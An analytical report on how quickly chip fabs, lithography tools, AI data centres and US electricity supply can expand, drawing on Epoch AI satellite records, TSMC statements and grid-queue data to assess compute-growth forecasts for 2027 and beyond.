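TSMC has nearly 20 chip and packaging plants in development worldwide, 13 of them in Taiwan. Two 3-nanometre fabs in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, are on especially short schedules. TSMC announced one in April 2026 and expected volume production in the first half of 2027, only about 9 to 14 months later. Since Wei says a fab takes two to three years to build, work was probably well under way before the announcement. In October 2026 the company said it had decided to build the other and expected volume production in the first half of 2028, 14 to 20 months later, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026). TSMC already runs a cluster of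 fabs in Tainan, with the staff, utilities and suppliers in place, and it may have begun preparing before it told investors.

Elon Musk's Terafab, a chip complex planned with Tesla and SpaceX, is much more ambitious. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that the project aims to produce a test chip in May or June 2027 and reach volume production in the second half of 2028, a schedule Musk admitted was very uncertain. If a newcomer met it, that would be strong evidence against Wei's claim that there are "no shortcuts". TSMC is also discussing whether it could use part of the complex, which would give the project an experienced operator.

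### Epoch AI's lead-time argument

Epoch AI has used these construction times to argue that the growth of AI computing will slow down. In its account, a small lab can rent more chips within days, a bigger one has to buy them, and an even bigger one has to put up a building for them. Eventually the order is so large that someone has to build a new fab.

| A lab's investment in computing | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
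|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to an existing fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in spending therefore adds about a year to the lead time. Investors would be reckless to spend a thousand times more at once, because nobody knows what the investment will earn. Epoch AI expects them to increase spending perhaps tenfold at a time, see whether the resulting AI makes money and then decide on the next increase. Longer lead times delay both that evidence and the next commitment.

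Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing equipment in 2025 and that this value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it to reach that level around 2035.

A trillion dollars is a little less than two tenfold increases from $15 billion, so the lead time grows by under two years. The rest of the five-year delay comes from the extra time added in earlier rounds of investment. Suppose a lab goes through one round for each 2.2-fold increase, and each round takes about four months longer than the one before. Five rounds would add 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, or five years in total. This matches Epoch AI's date, but only if each round starts after the results of the previous one are in. If investors let the rounds overlap, most of the delay disappears.

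The timelines seem to depend on whether chipmakers will pay for new fabs before they know what the current ones earn, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. TSMC spent $101 billion on new capacity in the previous three years and plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026. Chipmakers are already trying to order EUV machines for 2029 and 2030, before they have seen what this year's fabs earn. But when TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona in July, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, declined to give a timetable and said it would depend on the market (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) estimates that a single 2-nanometre fab costs $25–35 billion, and TSMC has kept the option of stopping after any one of them, much as Epoch AI's argument would predict.

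Epoch AI names several other things that would weaken its case. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's economic value before anyone deploys it. Companies can seek permits before they have raised the money. They can also pay to build faster. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is normal. The rate of a year per tenfold increase is also uncertain. Near the end of its article, Epoch AI gives the figure as eight months and says it might turn out to be four. At four months, the calculation above gives a delay of less than two years.

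The argument also has little bearing on 2027. It applies to a lab's whole stock of computing power, and Epoch AI thought labs could keep enlarging their biggest training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by devoting a larger share of that stock to them. Dean's 2027 chip output would come from fabs that already exist or are close to opening. The longest lead times apply to chip output after 2027.

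### How fast a latecomer could build lithography machines

New fabs need lithography machines, and ASML can't make enough of them. A second supplier would help, and China has the strongest reason to create one because export controls stop it from buying EUV machines. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Hamish Low, Joshua Turner and Romeo Dean, AI Futures Project, June 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate how long that would take China.

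The forecast covers two kinds of chipmaking machine. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines are older and can make 7-nanometre chips if the fab prints the finest layers in several passes. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines are needed to make chips at 5 nanometres and below in large volumes. For each kind, the forecast estimates when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use, because this can come more than a decade after a prototype makes a few working chips.

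One method is to assume that China will take as long as the whole industry did. Commercial EUV development began in 1997, and TSMC started making 5-nanometre chips with EUV machines 23 years later, in 2020. At that pace, China would reach the same point in 2038 if its serious effort began in 2015, or in 2044 if it began in 2021. The other method is to compare China's best prototype with an old ASML machine. Low, Turner and Dean judge the EUV prototype reported in 2025 to be about as advanced as ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 to 2008. ASML needed another 12 to 14 years to get from those tools to the machines TSMC used in 2020.

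| Method | 7-nanometre DUV | 5-nanometre EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Time the whole industry took | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Match to an old ASML machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

They start from these dates and adjust them. China knows which approaches worked, so it can skip dead ends such as the xenon light source that ASML tried before tin. It can hire former ASML staff, steal designs and take older machines apart, and the state will fund suppliers who have no commercial reason to take part. But Chinese fabs prefer ASML's machines whenever they can get them, so domestic toolmakers don't get the practice they need. Chinese suppliers of optics and light-sensitive chemicals also have far less experience than the firms ASML relied on.

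The date ranges in a forecast based only on ASML's history come mostly from different choices of starting point. They don't measure how much such projects vary, because only one has succeeded. Canon and Nikon also tried to make EUV machines and gave up, so ASML's history leaves out the chance of failure. ASML's pace also partly reflects what its customers would pay for at the time. It might have gone faster with a national emergency and unlimited money, but we can't tell from its history by how much.

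Dean, writing as romeo (2025), had earlier assumed faster progress. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* has China moving at twice ASML's speed, with 7-nanometre DUV machines in mass production in late 2027 and EUV machines between 2030 and 2032. After talking to experts, he said those dates were closer to his 30th percentile than his median. Doubling the speed in the prototype-matching method gives about 2029 or 2030 for DUV and 2031 or 2032 for EUV, so the 2027 date for DUV looks early even on his own assumption.

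Other estimates for DUV are earlier than the June forecast. The bank UBS expected Chinese DUV machines in volume within two to five years but thought EUV unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce (2026). The Chinese government wants chips from its EUV machine by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic, according to Tom's Hardware. Both dates are for the first working chips, so they could be right even if commercial production doesn't start until the late 2030s.

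### A fab decided on today

Suppose a company decides on 5 December 2026 to build a fab, and demand for AI chips jumps at the end of 2027, as it would in *AI 2027* once superintelligence arrives. The table shows timelines for an extra fab in Taiwan and a fab at a new US site. The Taiwan timeline uses the 14 to 20 months of the later Tainan fab, which TSMC announced as a new decision. The US timeline allows 6 to 18 months for permits, followed by the 918-day average from the 2010s. Both add Wei's one to two years to reach full output.

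| Milestone | Extra fab on an existing Taiwanese site | Fab on a new US site |
|---|---|---|
| Construction can begin | Within months | June 2027 to June 2028 |
| Volume production begins | February to August 2028 | December 2029 to December 2030 |
| Full output | February 2029 to August 2030 | December 2030 to December 2032 |

Neither fab is producing when demand jumps. The US dates may be too pessimistic for an experienced builder. If TSMC got its permits in six months and repeated its recent overseas pace (four or five quarters for the building and nine to eleven months from tool installation to production), the US fab would start production between about March and August 2029. In every case the chips still have to be packaged and installed in servers.

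A company that waited for the jump and decided in December 2027 to build a fab would get its first volume output in 2029 at the earliest, a year later than the table shows. So the million robots a month that *AI 2027* describes for the end of 2028 would need chips from fabs started by about 2026, or chips taken from other products.

### What AI direction could speed up

Permits are the easiest stage to shorten, and a government can do it without AI. In *AI 2027*, the special economic zones waive them. In a modest real example from VerWey, regulators gave Intel a flexible air permit for a fab in Oregon. The company made 150 to 200 equipment and process changes without seeking a new permit for each, which saved it hundreds of business days.

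Better management could also speed up the building work. The recent US average of 918 days is 11 months longer than Japan's average of 584, and much of that gap probably comes from experience and coordination. An AI that planned deliveries well and guided inexperienced workers might close it. Getting far below 584 days would be harder, since chipmakers have had strong reasons to build quickly for thirty years. Still, some projects were faster than the average, and few of those companies were willing to pay any price for speed.

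The wait for tools is harder to shorten. Epoch AI estimates that ASML's equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a fab planned at short notice would face that wait. In July 2026 TSMC said it foresaw no bottleneck to its expansion, because it works with toolmakers well in advance. This suggests that the fabs it has already planned will get their tools on time, but not that tools would be available for an unplanned surge in construction. An AI could reduce the wait by moving machines from less urgent production, as TSMC already does when it converts 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips. Even a superintelligence could not expand ASML's output within a month, because ASML's own suppliers have lead times too.

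Raising yields is hard to speed up because a leading-edge wafer takes roughly three months to go through all its layers. Engineers who change an early step may wait most of that time to see the effect on finished chips, so they can complete only about four such cycles a year in sequence. AI could run more experiments in parallel and learn more from each one, and it might predict some results without making the wafer. TSMC allows five to seven years to develop a new process and bring it to volume production. Research takes up more of that time than it does in raising yields, so AI has more room to help. But a new process begun in December 2027 would have to take less than half that time to matter before 2030.

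Chipmakers could respond faster to a surge in demand if they built the shell and clean room beforehand. A company that had done so could go from installing tools to production in nine to eleven months, if TSMC's schedule for its second Arizona fab is a fair guide. But before the demand appeared, someone would have to pay for a building that might stand empty and reserve the machines for it.

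## Data-centre construction seen in satellite images and permits

Data centres go up faster than fabs, and outsiders can watch them much more easily, because a large site is visible from space and its builders have to file for permits. In November 2025, Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, began publishing dated histories of the largest AI sites. These let anyone compare the month a site was supposed to reach a given size with the month it did.

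### How Epoch AI measures a site

Epoch AI finds data-centre sites through company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media, according to its *Methodology*. It finds some by accident, as when it was looking for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio and came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. It then studies satellite images for equipment that a warehouse doesn't have: large fans or cooling towers outside the building or on its roof, rows of diesel backup generators, and an electrical substation.

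The cooling equipment gives an estimate of the site's size, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat:

1. Researchers count the cooling units and estimate each one's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans.
2. They add up the capacities and divide by a factor for heat from lights and power supplies. The result is IT power.
3. They multiply IT power by about 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, or 1.4 for other builders, to get facility power.

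At a Google site in Omaha, the method gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly matching the water flow stated in a permit. But when the researchers mistook the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for another type, they got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Where they know how many chips a site has, they use the chips' power needs instead, which is more reliable. Epoch AI reckons that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If it estimates 946 MW, the true figure could therefore easily be anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 MW.

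Permits and company statements fill some of the gaps in satellite images. Air-quality permits list the generators, and sometimes the number of buildings and the owner. *Microsoft's newest AI 'superfactory' opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) used public records to place Microsoft's new building on a 615-acre campus developed by another company, QTS. Drones can help too. In August 2026, infrared video of six large tents at Prometheus showed hot roof vents on four of them, while the gas plant next door was running at 69% of its capacity.

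Epoch AI dates three milestones for each site. Construction starts when satellite images or permits show land clearing or building work. The site counts as operational 150 days after a building's roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. It reaches gigawatt scale when its total facility power passes 1 GW. Free satellite images are available about every three days, so roofs are fairly easy to date, but the date the computers inside start running is usually an estimate.

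### What the dataset leaves out

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* dataset started with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because nobody knows exactly how much AI computing power the world has.

The missing half probably includes many sites below 100 MW, which attract less attention. Amazon's standard data centres are also hard to measure because they have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment. Many governments outside the US publish fewer permits. The researchers include a planned site only once construction has begun, so the dataset extends at most two or three years ahead.

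Size figures also depend on what counts as one data centre. Epoch AI usually groups buildings together if they have the same operator or chip owner and stand within about 10 km of each other. In *Data Centers 2026*, the newsletter Data Center Richness ranks the biggest campuses and puts two groups of Google campuses at the top, one around Omaha and one around Columbus. It quotes an estimate that Google's Columbus sites exceed 1 GW but use only about half of that for AI.

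### Five sites that were due to pass a gigawatt in 2026

In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. It expected the sites it tracked to take between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. The one-year case was Colossus 2 in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX). Epoch AI didn't name the 3.6-year site.

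The results come from Epoch AI's build records: *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Meta Prometheus* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The records give IT power, so the facility power in the table is calculated with the multipliers above, using a range for Microsoft and Meta. The Abilene figures instead use Epoch AI's own estimate of 147 MW of facility power per building.

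| Site | Land clearing began | Forecast for 1 GW of facility power | What happened | Time from clearing to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | February 2024 | January 2026 | Passed 1 GW in late March 2026 | 2.1 years |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (xAI) | February 2025 | February 2026 | Passed 1 GW by mid-June 2026 | 1.3 years |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | April 2023 | March 2026, "borderline" | Finished in June 2026 at 0.76–0.89 GW | Never |
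| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | April 2022 | May 2026 | 0.81–0.95 GW at the end of November 2026; on course for 1 GW between January and July 2027 | 4.8–5.3 years |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | May 2024 | July 2026 | Passed 1 GW around the start of November 2026 | 2.4 years |

Three of the five sites reached their targets, each two to four months late. The Abilene date is the least certain because Epoch AI estimated the opening of the last two of the site's eight buildings from how long an earlier one took. In September, Oracle said its customer had the other six, with 618 MW of IT power, or about 0.9 GW for the whole site.

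Delays of two to four months matter even for projects that take two years, because Epoch AI made these forecasts in November 2025, when the sites were well under way and the forecast dates were only two to eight months off. New Carlisle was two months from its forecast date but took about four and a half months, and Colossus 2 was three months away but took seven. Forecasts for sites where nobody has poured concrete yet should be less accurate.

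Some of the delay at Prometheus came from a change in what Epoch AI counted. In April 2026 it removed five ordinary Meta data centres and a tent from its count for the site after an industry expert said they weren't for AI, according to its *Changelog*. Meta also started clearing the land in 2022, before the AI boom, so five years is a poor guide to how long a company needs when it sets out to build a gigawatt of AI computing.

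Fewer sites pass one gigawatt when only IT power is counted. In September 2026 the largest operating site was Colossus 2, at an estimated 946 MW. New Carlisle overtook it in October with 1,037 MW. By the end of November Colossus 2 led again with 1,246 MW, according to Epoch AI, and the two were the only tracked sites with more than a gigawatt of IT power. These figures are for capacity, and data centres typically draw 60–80% of it on average because chips sit idle and equipment needs maintenance.

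### How Colossus 2 went up so quickly

xAI didn't start with an empty field. In March 2025 it bought a warehouse of a million square feet, and six months later it had 200 MW running, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*. It put its gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get them approved sooner. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, by a market research firm, put the site's generating capacity at about 1.3 GW, including batteries. Epoch AI's 946 MW of IT power comes to about 1.3 GW for the whole site, so the two estimates agree.

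Even xAI's Colossus 2 missed its own targets by months. CRE Daily reported plans for more than 1 GW by the end of the quarter, meaning December 2025 at the latest. In January 2026 Musk announced that the site had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI found only about 350 MW of cooling there, too little for the 550,000 chips the company advertised, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site passed 1 GW about five months after the announcement.

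Company claims can also make a build look shorter by counting from a later start. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. In Epoch AI's record, land clearing began in February 2024 and the seven buildings were running by June 2025, which is 16 months, more than twice as long. Measured from Amazon's September 2024 start date, New Carlisle took about 18 months to reach a gigawatt.

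### The months after the roof is on

The 150-day rule probably explains some of the optimism in the forecasts. Crews still have to install chillers, generators, racks and network cables after they finish the roof, then test everything. Five months has usually been too short for this:

- At New Carlisle, one building took about six months to go from a finished roof to operation, and another up to seven and a half.
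- At Abilene, Building 4 had a roof by late September 2025 and started running around late May 2026, eight months later.
- At Prometheus, a group of tents had roofs by January 2026 and opened at the end of November, more than ten months later, because their gas plant wasn't ready.
- At Fayetteville, Building 4 took between four and eight months. Its roof was almost complete in mid-October 2025 and finished by mid-February 2026, and the building was running by mid-June.

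A typical figure of seven months instead of five would explain all of the delay at New Carlisle and about half of the delay at Abilene. The gas plant at Prometheus is a different kind of problem because the wait was for electricity.

The rule led Epoch AI to overestimate the power running at Stargate's Abilene site. On 17 April 2026 it reported 0.6 GW, since four of the eight buildings looked finished. Five days later Oracle posted that only 200 MW was operational there, apparently counting IT power. Epoch AI then halved its estimate to 0.3 GW of facility power.

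### Stargate

Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build AI data centres across the US. In April 2026 it had seven sites. The corrected version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists 0.3 GW of facility power in operation, all in Abilene, and over 9 GW planned by 2029. Nine gigawatts is a little less than New York City uses on its hottest day.

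| Site | Construction began | Planned facility power | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Q2 2024 | 1.2 GW | Q4 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Q3 2025 | 2.0 GW | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | Q3 2025 | 1.2 GW | Q4 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Q4 2025 | 2.2 GW | Q4 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Q4 2025 | 1.4 GW | Q4 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Q1 2026 | 1.3 GW | Q4 2028 |
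| Lordstown, Ohio | Q4 2025 | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown |

Five of the sites, with a combined 8.1 GW, have the same completion date. The date probably reflects the project's overall deadline, since five separate construction schedules seem unlikely to end in the same quarter by chance. The schedules aren't unreasonable, though, as they allow 2¾ to 3¼ years for each site, and Abilene took 2.4 years to pass a gigawatt.

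Abilene has since grown about fourfold, to an estimated 824 MW of IT power, or 1.2 GW for the whole site. The other sites are well behind. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* recorded no power online at that site, which is planned to have 1,400 MW of IT power. The developer had promised to finish the first building in late 2026, but that promise did not include working computers.

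Dean expected the leading AI company to be using about 10 GW at the end of 2027. Stargate would give OpenAI a similar amount a year later, if all its sites are finished on time. OpenAI also rents computing elsewhere, probably including at Microsoft's sites in Georgia and Wisconsin.

### What delays a site that has chips and power

A long wait for electricity is often the biggest problem, and many builders now put gas plants on site to avoid it. Difficulty financing and buying equipment on this scale, political opposition, and changes of plan can also delay a project, according to Epoch AI's report on Stargate.

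Equipment delays show up clearly in the images. In February 2026, five buildings at New Carlisle were finished except for a few generators, and they didn't open until late March. At Abilene, the substation that would supply most of the campus was still incomplete in September 2025 and looked "close to completion" in January 2026. A missing transformer or chiller can delay a builder by months even if it already has all its chips.

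Labour shortages are harder to assess. Epoch AI uses the number of parked cars in satellite images to judge whether crews are still working inside a building, but the images can't show how many electricians a contractor tried and failed to hire. A shortage of skilled workers would look much the same from above as a late delivery, since either could leave a roofed building out of operation for longer than expected. A shortage could well be part of the reason that buildings take seven or eight months to fit out, but we can't tell from this evidence.

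Local opposition has become a serious obstacle in the US. Residents blocked $68 billion of data-centre projects in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China puts AI compute into orbit with Supercomputing-1 satellite*. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $12 billion goes on the building, land and utilities. The blocked projects therefore amount to about 1.8 GW if the $68 billion includes chips, and more than 5 GW if it doesn't. Some of them will presumably move to places with less opposition, so their capacity would be delayed rather than lost.

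Lordstown has banned future data centres, and people in Saline Township are still fighting the Stargate site there. A Fox News poll in summer 2026 found that 70% of voters opposed AI data centres in their own area, according to The Vanguard USA's *China's orbital data centers and NASA chief's AI race pitch*. Local opposition mostly affects sites that don't have permission yet, so it will affect capacity more in 2028 and 2029 than in 2027.

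Companies also change their plans. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW but then moved the added capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the neighbouring 900 MW site. In Wisconsin, Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in January 2025 and later redrew it as nine buildings. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the campus to be complete by September 2027. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives May 2028, a slip of eight months in less than a year. The first building opened in April 2026, only about a month late.

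### Huawei's site at Horinger

The best-documented Chinese AI site doesn't support the common view that China builds faster than the US, although average fab construction times from the 2010s do. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, began clearing land at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, in October 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the first building opened 20 months later with 42 MW of IT power. The site had reached 170 MW by August 2026 and should have 351 MW by early 2028. Each building takes about two years, roughly as long as the whole gigawatt campus at New Carlisle took.

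The Horinger site had about 81,000 H100e, 7% of what Colossus 2 had at the time, but 18% of the power, so each megawatt at Horinger does about 40% as much computing. Huawei's chips are less efficient and scarce. Only about three quarters of the racks in the area are in use. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news article on Epoch AI's study, concludes that China is limited by chips rather than electricity. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits chip production. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable HBM in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

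Horinger is therefore weak evidence of how fast Chinese builders could work, because a company that expects to receive 100,000 chips over two years has no reason to build a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in one year. Other Chinese projects are larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts that site, also in Inner Mongolia, at 221 MW of IT power and projects 700 MW by the third quarter of 2027. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the AI company DeepSeek is planning a site of about 1 GW in the same area, which could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028.

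### How much can go up at once

The record suggests that a gigawatt site takes about one to three years to build. An experienced builder with an existing shell and its own power can finish in 15 or 16 months, but two to two and a half years is more usual. These times come from the successful cases, because Epoch AI picked the five sites for being close to finishing, and even so two of them fell short.

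The scenarios require dozens of gigawatts a year, so the number of sites under construction at once matters more than the speed of any one of them. In *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, Arnold (2026) of the research firm BloombergNEF counted 23.1 GW of IT capacity under construction at 831 sites worldwide at the end of September 2025, including 15.9 GW in the US. The count covers all data centres, including those for ordinary cloud services, and the average site was only 28 MW.

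Builders started building 3.8 GW in that quarter, an annual rate of about 15 GW, which is 18 to 21 GW when measured as facility power. At that rate, the 23.1 GW under construction implies an average construction time of about a year and a half, so most of what opens in 2027 started between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Dean's forecast needs 33 GW of new AI facility power in 2027. To meet it, starts would have had to rise 60–80% above their late-2025 rate, with every new site used for AI.

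Roughly 20 to 30 GW of new AI facility power in 2027 looks achievable, and 33 GW is possible but would need nearly everything to go right. BloombergNEF expected spending by the largest operators to rise by about two thirds in 2026, and it thought late reporting had made the autumn figure too low. From 19 October to 5 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded about 750 MW of new IT power at seven sites, from Texas to Inner Mongolia. At that rate, the tracked sites alone would add 15 GW a year, and they hold less than half of the world's AI computing. But 18 days is a short window, and more than a quarter of the total was Epoch AI's estimate for the last two buildings at Abilene.

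The largest planned sites will add little capacity in 2027. Four of the top five in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* have completion dates in 2028, including Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, with 1,632 MW of IT power (Epoch AI, *Meta Hyperion*). The biggest, Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, would have 2,263 MW of IT power, or around 3 GW for the whole site. To build the 10 GW cluster that Aschenbrenner forecast for about 2028, a company would have to link at least three campuses of that size.

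A new gigawatt site is very unlikely to be built in time to change this. Even at the speed of Colossus 2, a site had to break ground by about September 2026 to reach 1 GW by the end of December 2027. Any such site is already visible in satellite images, unless it starts from existing buildings.

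## Whether electricity supply can keep up

The tents at Meta's Prometheus site were waiting for a gas plant, even though US power plants produce far more electricity than the tents needed. Meta could use that electricity only if it reached the site.

A country's generating capacity is the most its power plants could produce at once, but a data centre needs electricity at one place by one date. Its wait for that electricity, called time to power, depends on whether nearby plants have spare output, whether high-voltage lines can carry it, and whether the utility can get transformers to lower the voltage. Data centres used 3–4% of US electricity in early 2026, according to Patel. In Virginia the share was already about 26% in 2023, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, projects 41–59% by 2030, as reported by Quartz (2026).

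### 50 GW as a share of the national total

Dean compared his 50 GW of American AI power with national generating capacity, which he expected to grow by only 70 GW, from 1,280 GW in early 2025 to 1,350 GW at the end of 2027. Growth has been much faster. Developers added 53 GW in 2025, the most in a year since 2002, and planned another 86 GW for 2026, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. By this measure, 50 GW looks easy to supply, even after subtracting the plants that closed.

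But solar farms account for 43.4 GW of the 86 GW, batteries for 24 GW, wind for 11.8 GW and gas for only 6.3 GW. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and batteries only store what other plants have generated. Grid operators therefore also count firm capacity, the amount they can rely on when supply is tightest. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Patel's firm, estimates that the US adds barely 15 GW of firm capacity a year, rising to 20 GW or more by the end of the decade. Data centers have to share that capacity with homes, factories and chip fabs.

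In *AI 2027*, US AI power grows from 33 to 50 GW during 2027, an increase of 17 GW. With Dean's lower total for 2026 and the same American share, the increase is about 26 GW. Even if AI companies got all the new firm capacity, they would be 2 to 11 GW short. They could once have made up the difference from spare capacity, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect that to run out by 2027. In its auction for 2027–28, PJM, the grid operator for an area stretching from Illinois to North Carolina, secured a reserve of 14.4% above expected peak demand, about 6.5 GW short of its 20% target.

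The shortfall may be smaller than this, because data centres rarely draw their full capacity and the US probably started from a higher base than Dean assumed. He assumed 15 GW of AI power worldwide at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts it at about 30 GW. Roughly three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing was in the US in 2025, which suggests about 22 GW there. Reaching 50 GW by the end of 2027 would then take about 14 GW a year. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) forecast more than 28 GW in the US by 2026, which is consistent with these figures.

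Other counts are much lower. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI put US AI power demand at 5 GW and expected it to pass 50 GW by 2030, according to S&P Global. Demand can't have grown from 5 to 22 GW in about four months, so most of the difference must come from what the analysts counted. Anyone grading the 50 GW forecast in December 2027 will have to choose a method first, and that choice could shift the date when demand reaches 50 GW by several years.

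China's electricity supply has far more room for AI. The country connected 429 GW of new capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the US, according to an analyst quoted by the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of that, so the total overstates firm supply, as the American figures do. But China added 54 GW of coal and gas plants that year, more than all the power Dean expected American AI to need in 2027. Chinese AI companies seem to be short of chips instead, judging by the part-empty racks around Huawei's Horinger site.

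### Queues, turbines and transformers

A developer must join a queue to connect a power plant to the American grid. The grid operator studies how the plant would affect the network and which upgrades it would require, and then the developer and operator sign an agreement. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counts these requests every year. In its July 2026 edition, as summarised by the American Public Power Association, 2,061 GW of generation and storage was waiting, well over the country's existing capacity.

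Most of the generating capacity in the queue for a grid connection will never be built. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and developers had withdrawn 75%. Many developers file requests for several possible projects, or can't get land, permits, customers or loans. More than 40% of capacity drops out even after a connection agreement. Gas is the most useful fuel for data centres that run all day, and the gas capacity in the queue grew 86% in a year to 253 GW. But only 18% of it, about 46 GW, had at least a draft agreement. If 40% of that drops out, about 27 GW is left, spread over several years.

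The plants that do get built take more than five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. Well over three of those years pass before anyone signs an agreement, and much of that time goes on studies and negotiation, which better software or capable AI could shorten. Some grid operators have begun using AI tools for this work. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, which tracks the requests, reports faster timelines in the first half of the year and a queue of 1,919 GW at the end of June.

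Faster paperwork won't help a developer who can't get a turbine. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and buyers now wait three to four years instead of the usual 18 months or so. Quartz reports waits of up to seven years in some cases. In some regions, the most efficient gas plants take four to six years from planning to operation, two or three times as long as Aschenbrenner allowed in 2024. Transformers take nearly as long to get as turbines. Waits averaged 128 weeks for large transformers and 144 weeks for the units that raise a power plant's voltage for the grid, according to Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait for the second kind at three to four years.

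The table applies these waits to a project that needs everything in place by the end of December 2027.

| What a project needs | Wait, as of 2026 | Latest start for December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks | July 2025 |
| Transformer for a new power plant | 144 weeks to 4 years | December 2023 to March 2025 |
| Gas turbine | 3–4 years, sometimes up to 7 | December 2023 to December 2024 |
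| New power plant, from joining the queue | More than 5 years | Before December 2022 |
| New high-voltage line | 5–10 years | 2017 to 2022 |

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, when only the first of these deadlines was still ahead. Someone who ordered a turbine in 2023 may well have waited less than the 2026 figure, so the real deadlines were probably a little later. New grid power for 2027 therefore has to come from projects that developers started before the scenario came out. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who track about 40,000 American generators and check construction by satellite, expect less than 10 GW of new gas capacity in each of 2026 and 2027.

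A data centre also needs its own grid connection, separate from the queue for power plants. The same team describes a pattern in which a utility agrees to supply 500 MW in 2027, then says it can't deliver until 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers aren't available. The customer may have put up a large deposit, but the utility often pays no penalty for being late.

### What the IEA sees from space and expects by 2030

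The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts, has also begun tracking AI sites by satellite. In 2026 it found that the capacity of data centres designed specifically for AI had more than tripled in 18 months. That is a little more than doubling every year, almost exactly the growth rate in Dean's table.

Electricity use has grown more slowly. AI-focused data centres consumed 50% more in 2025 than in 2024, and all data centres 17% more. This is probably partly because operators fill new buildings gradually and the largest new sites make up only part of the total.

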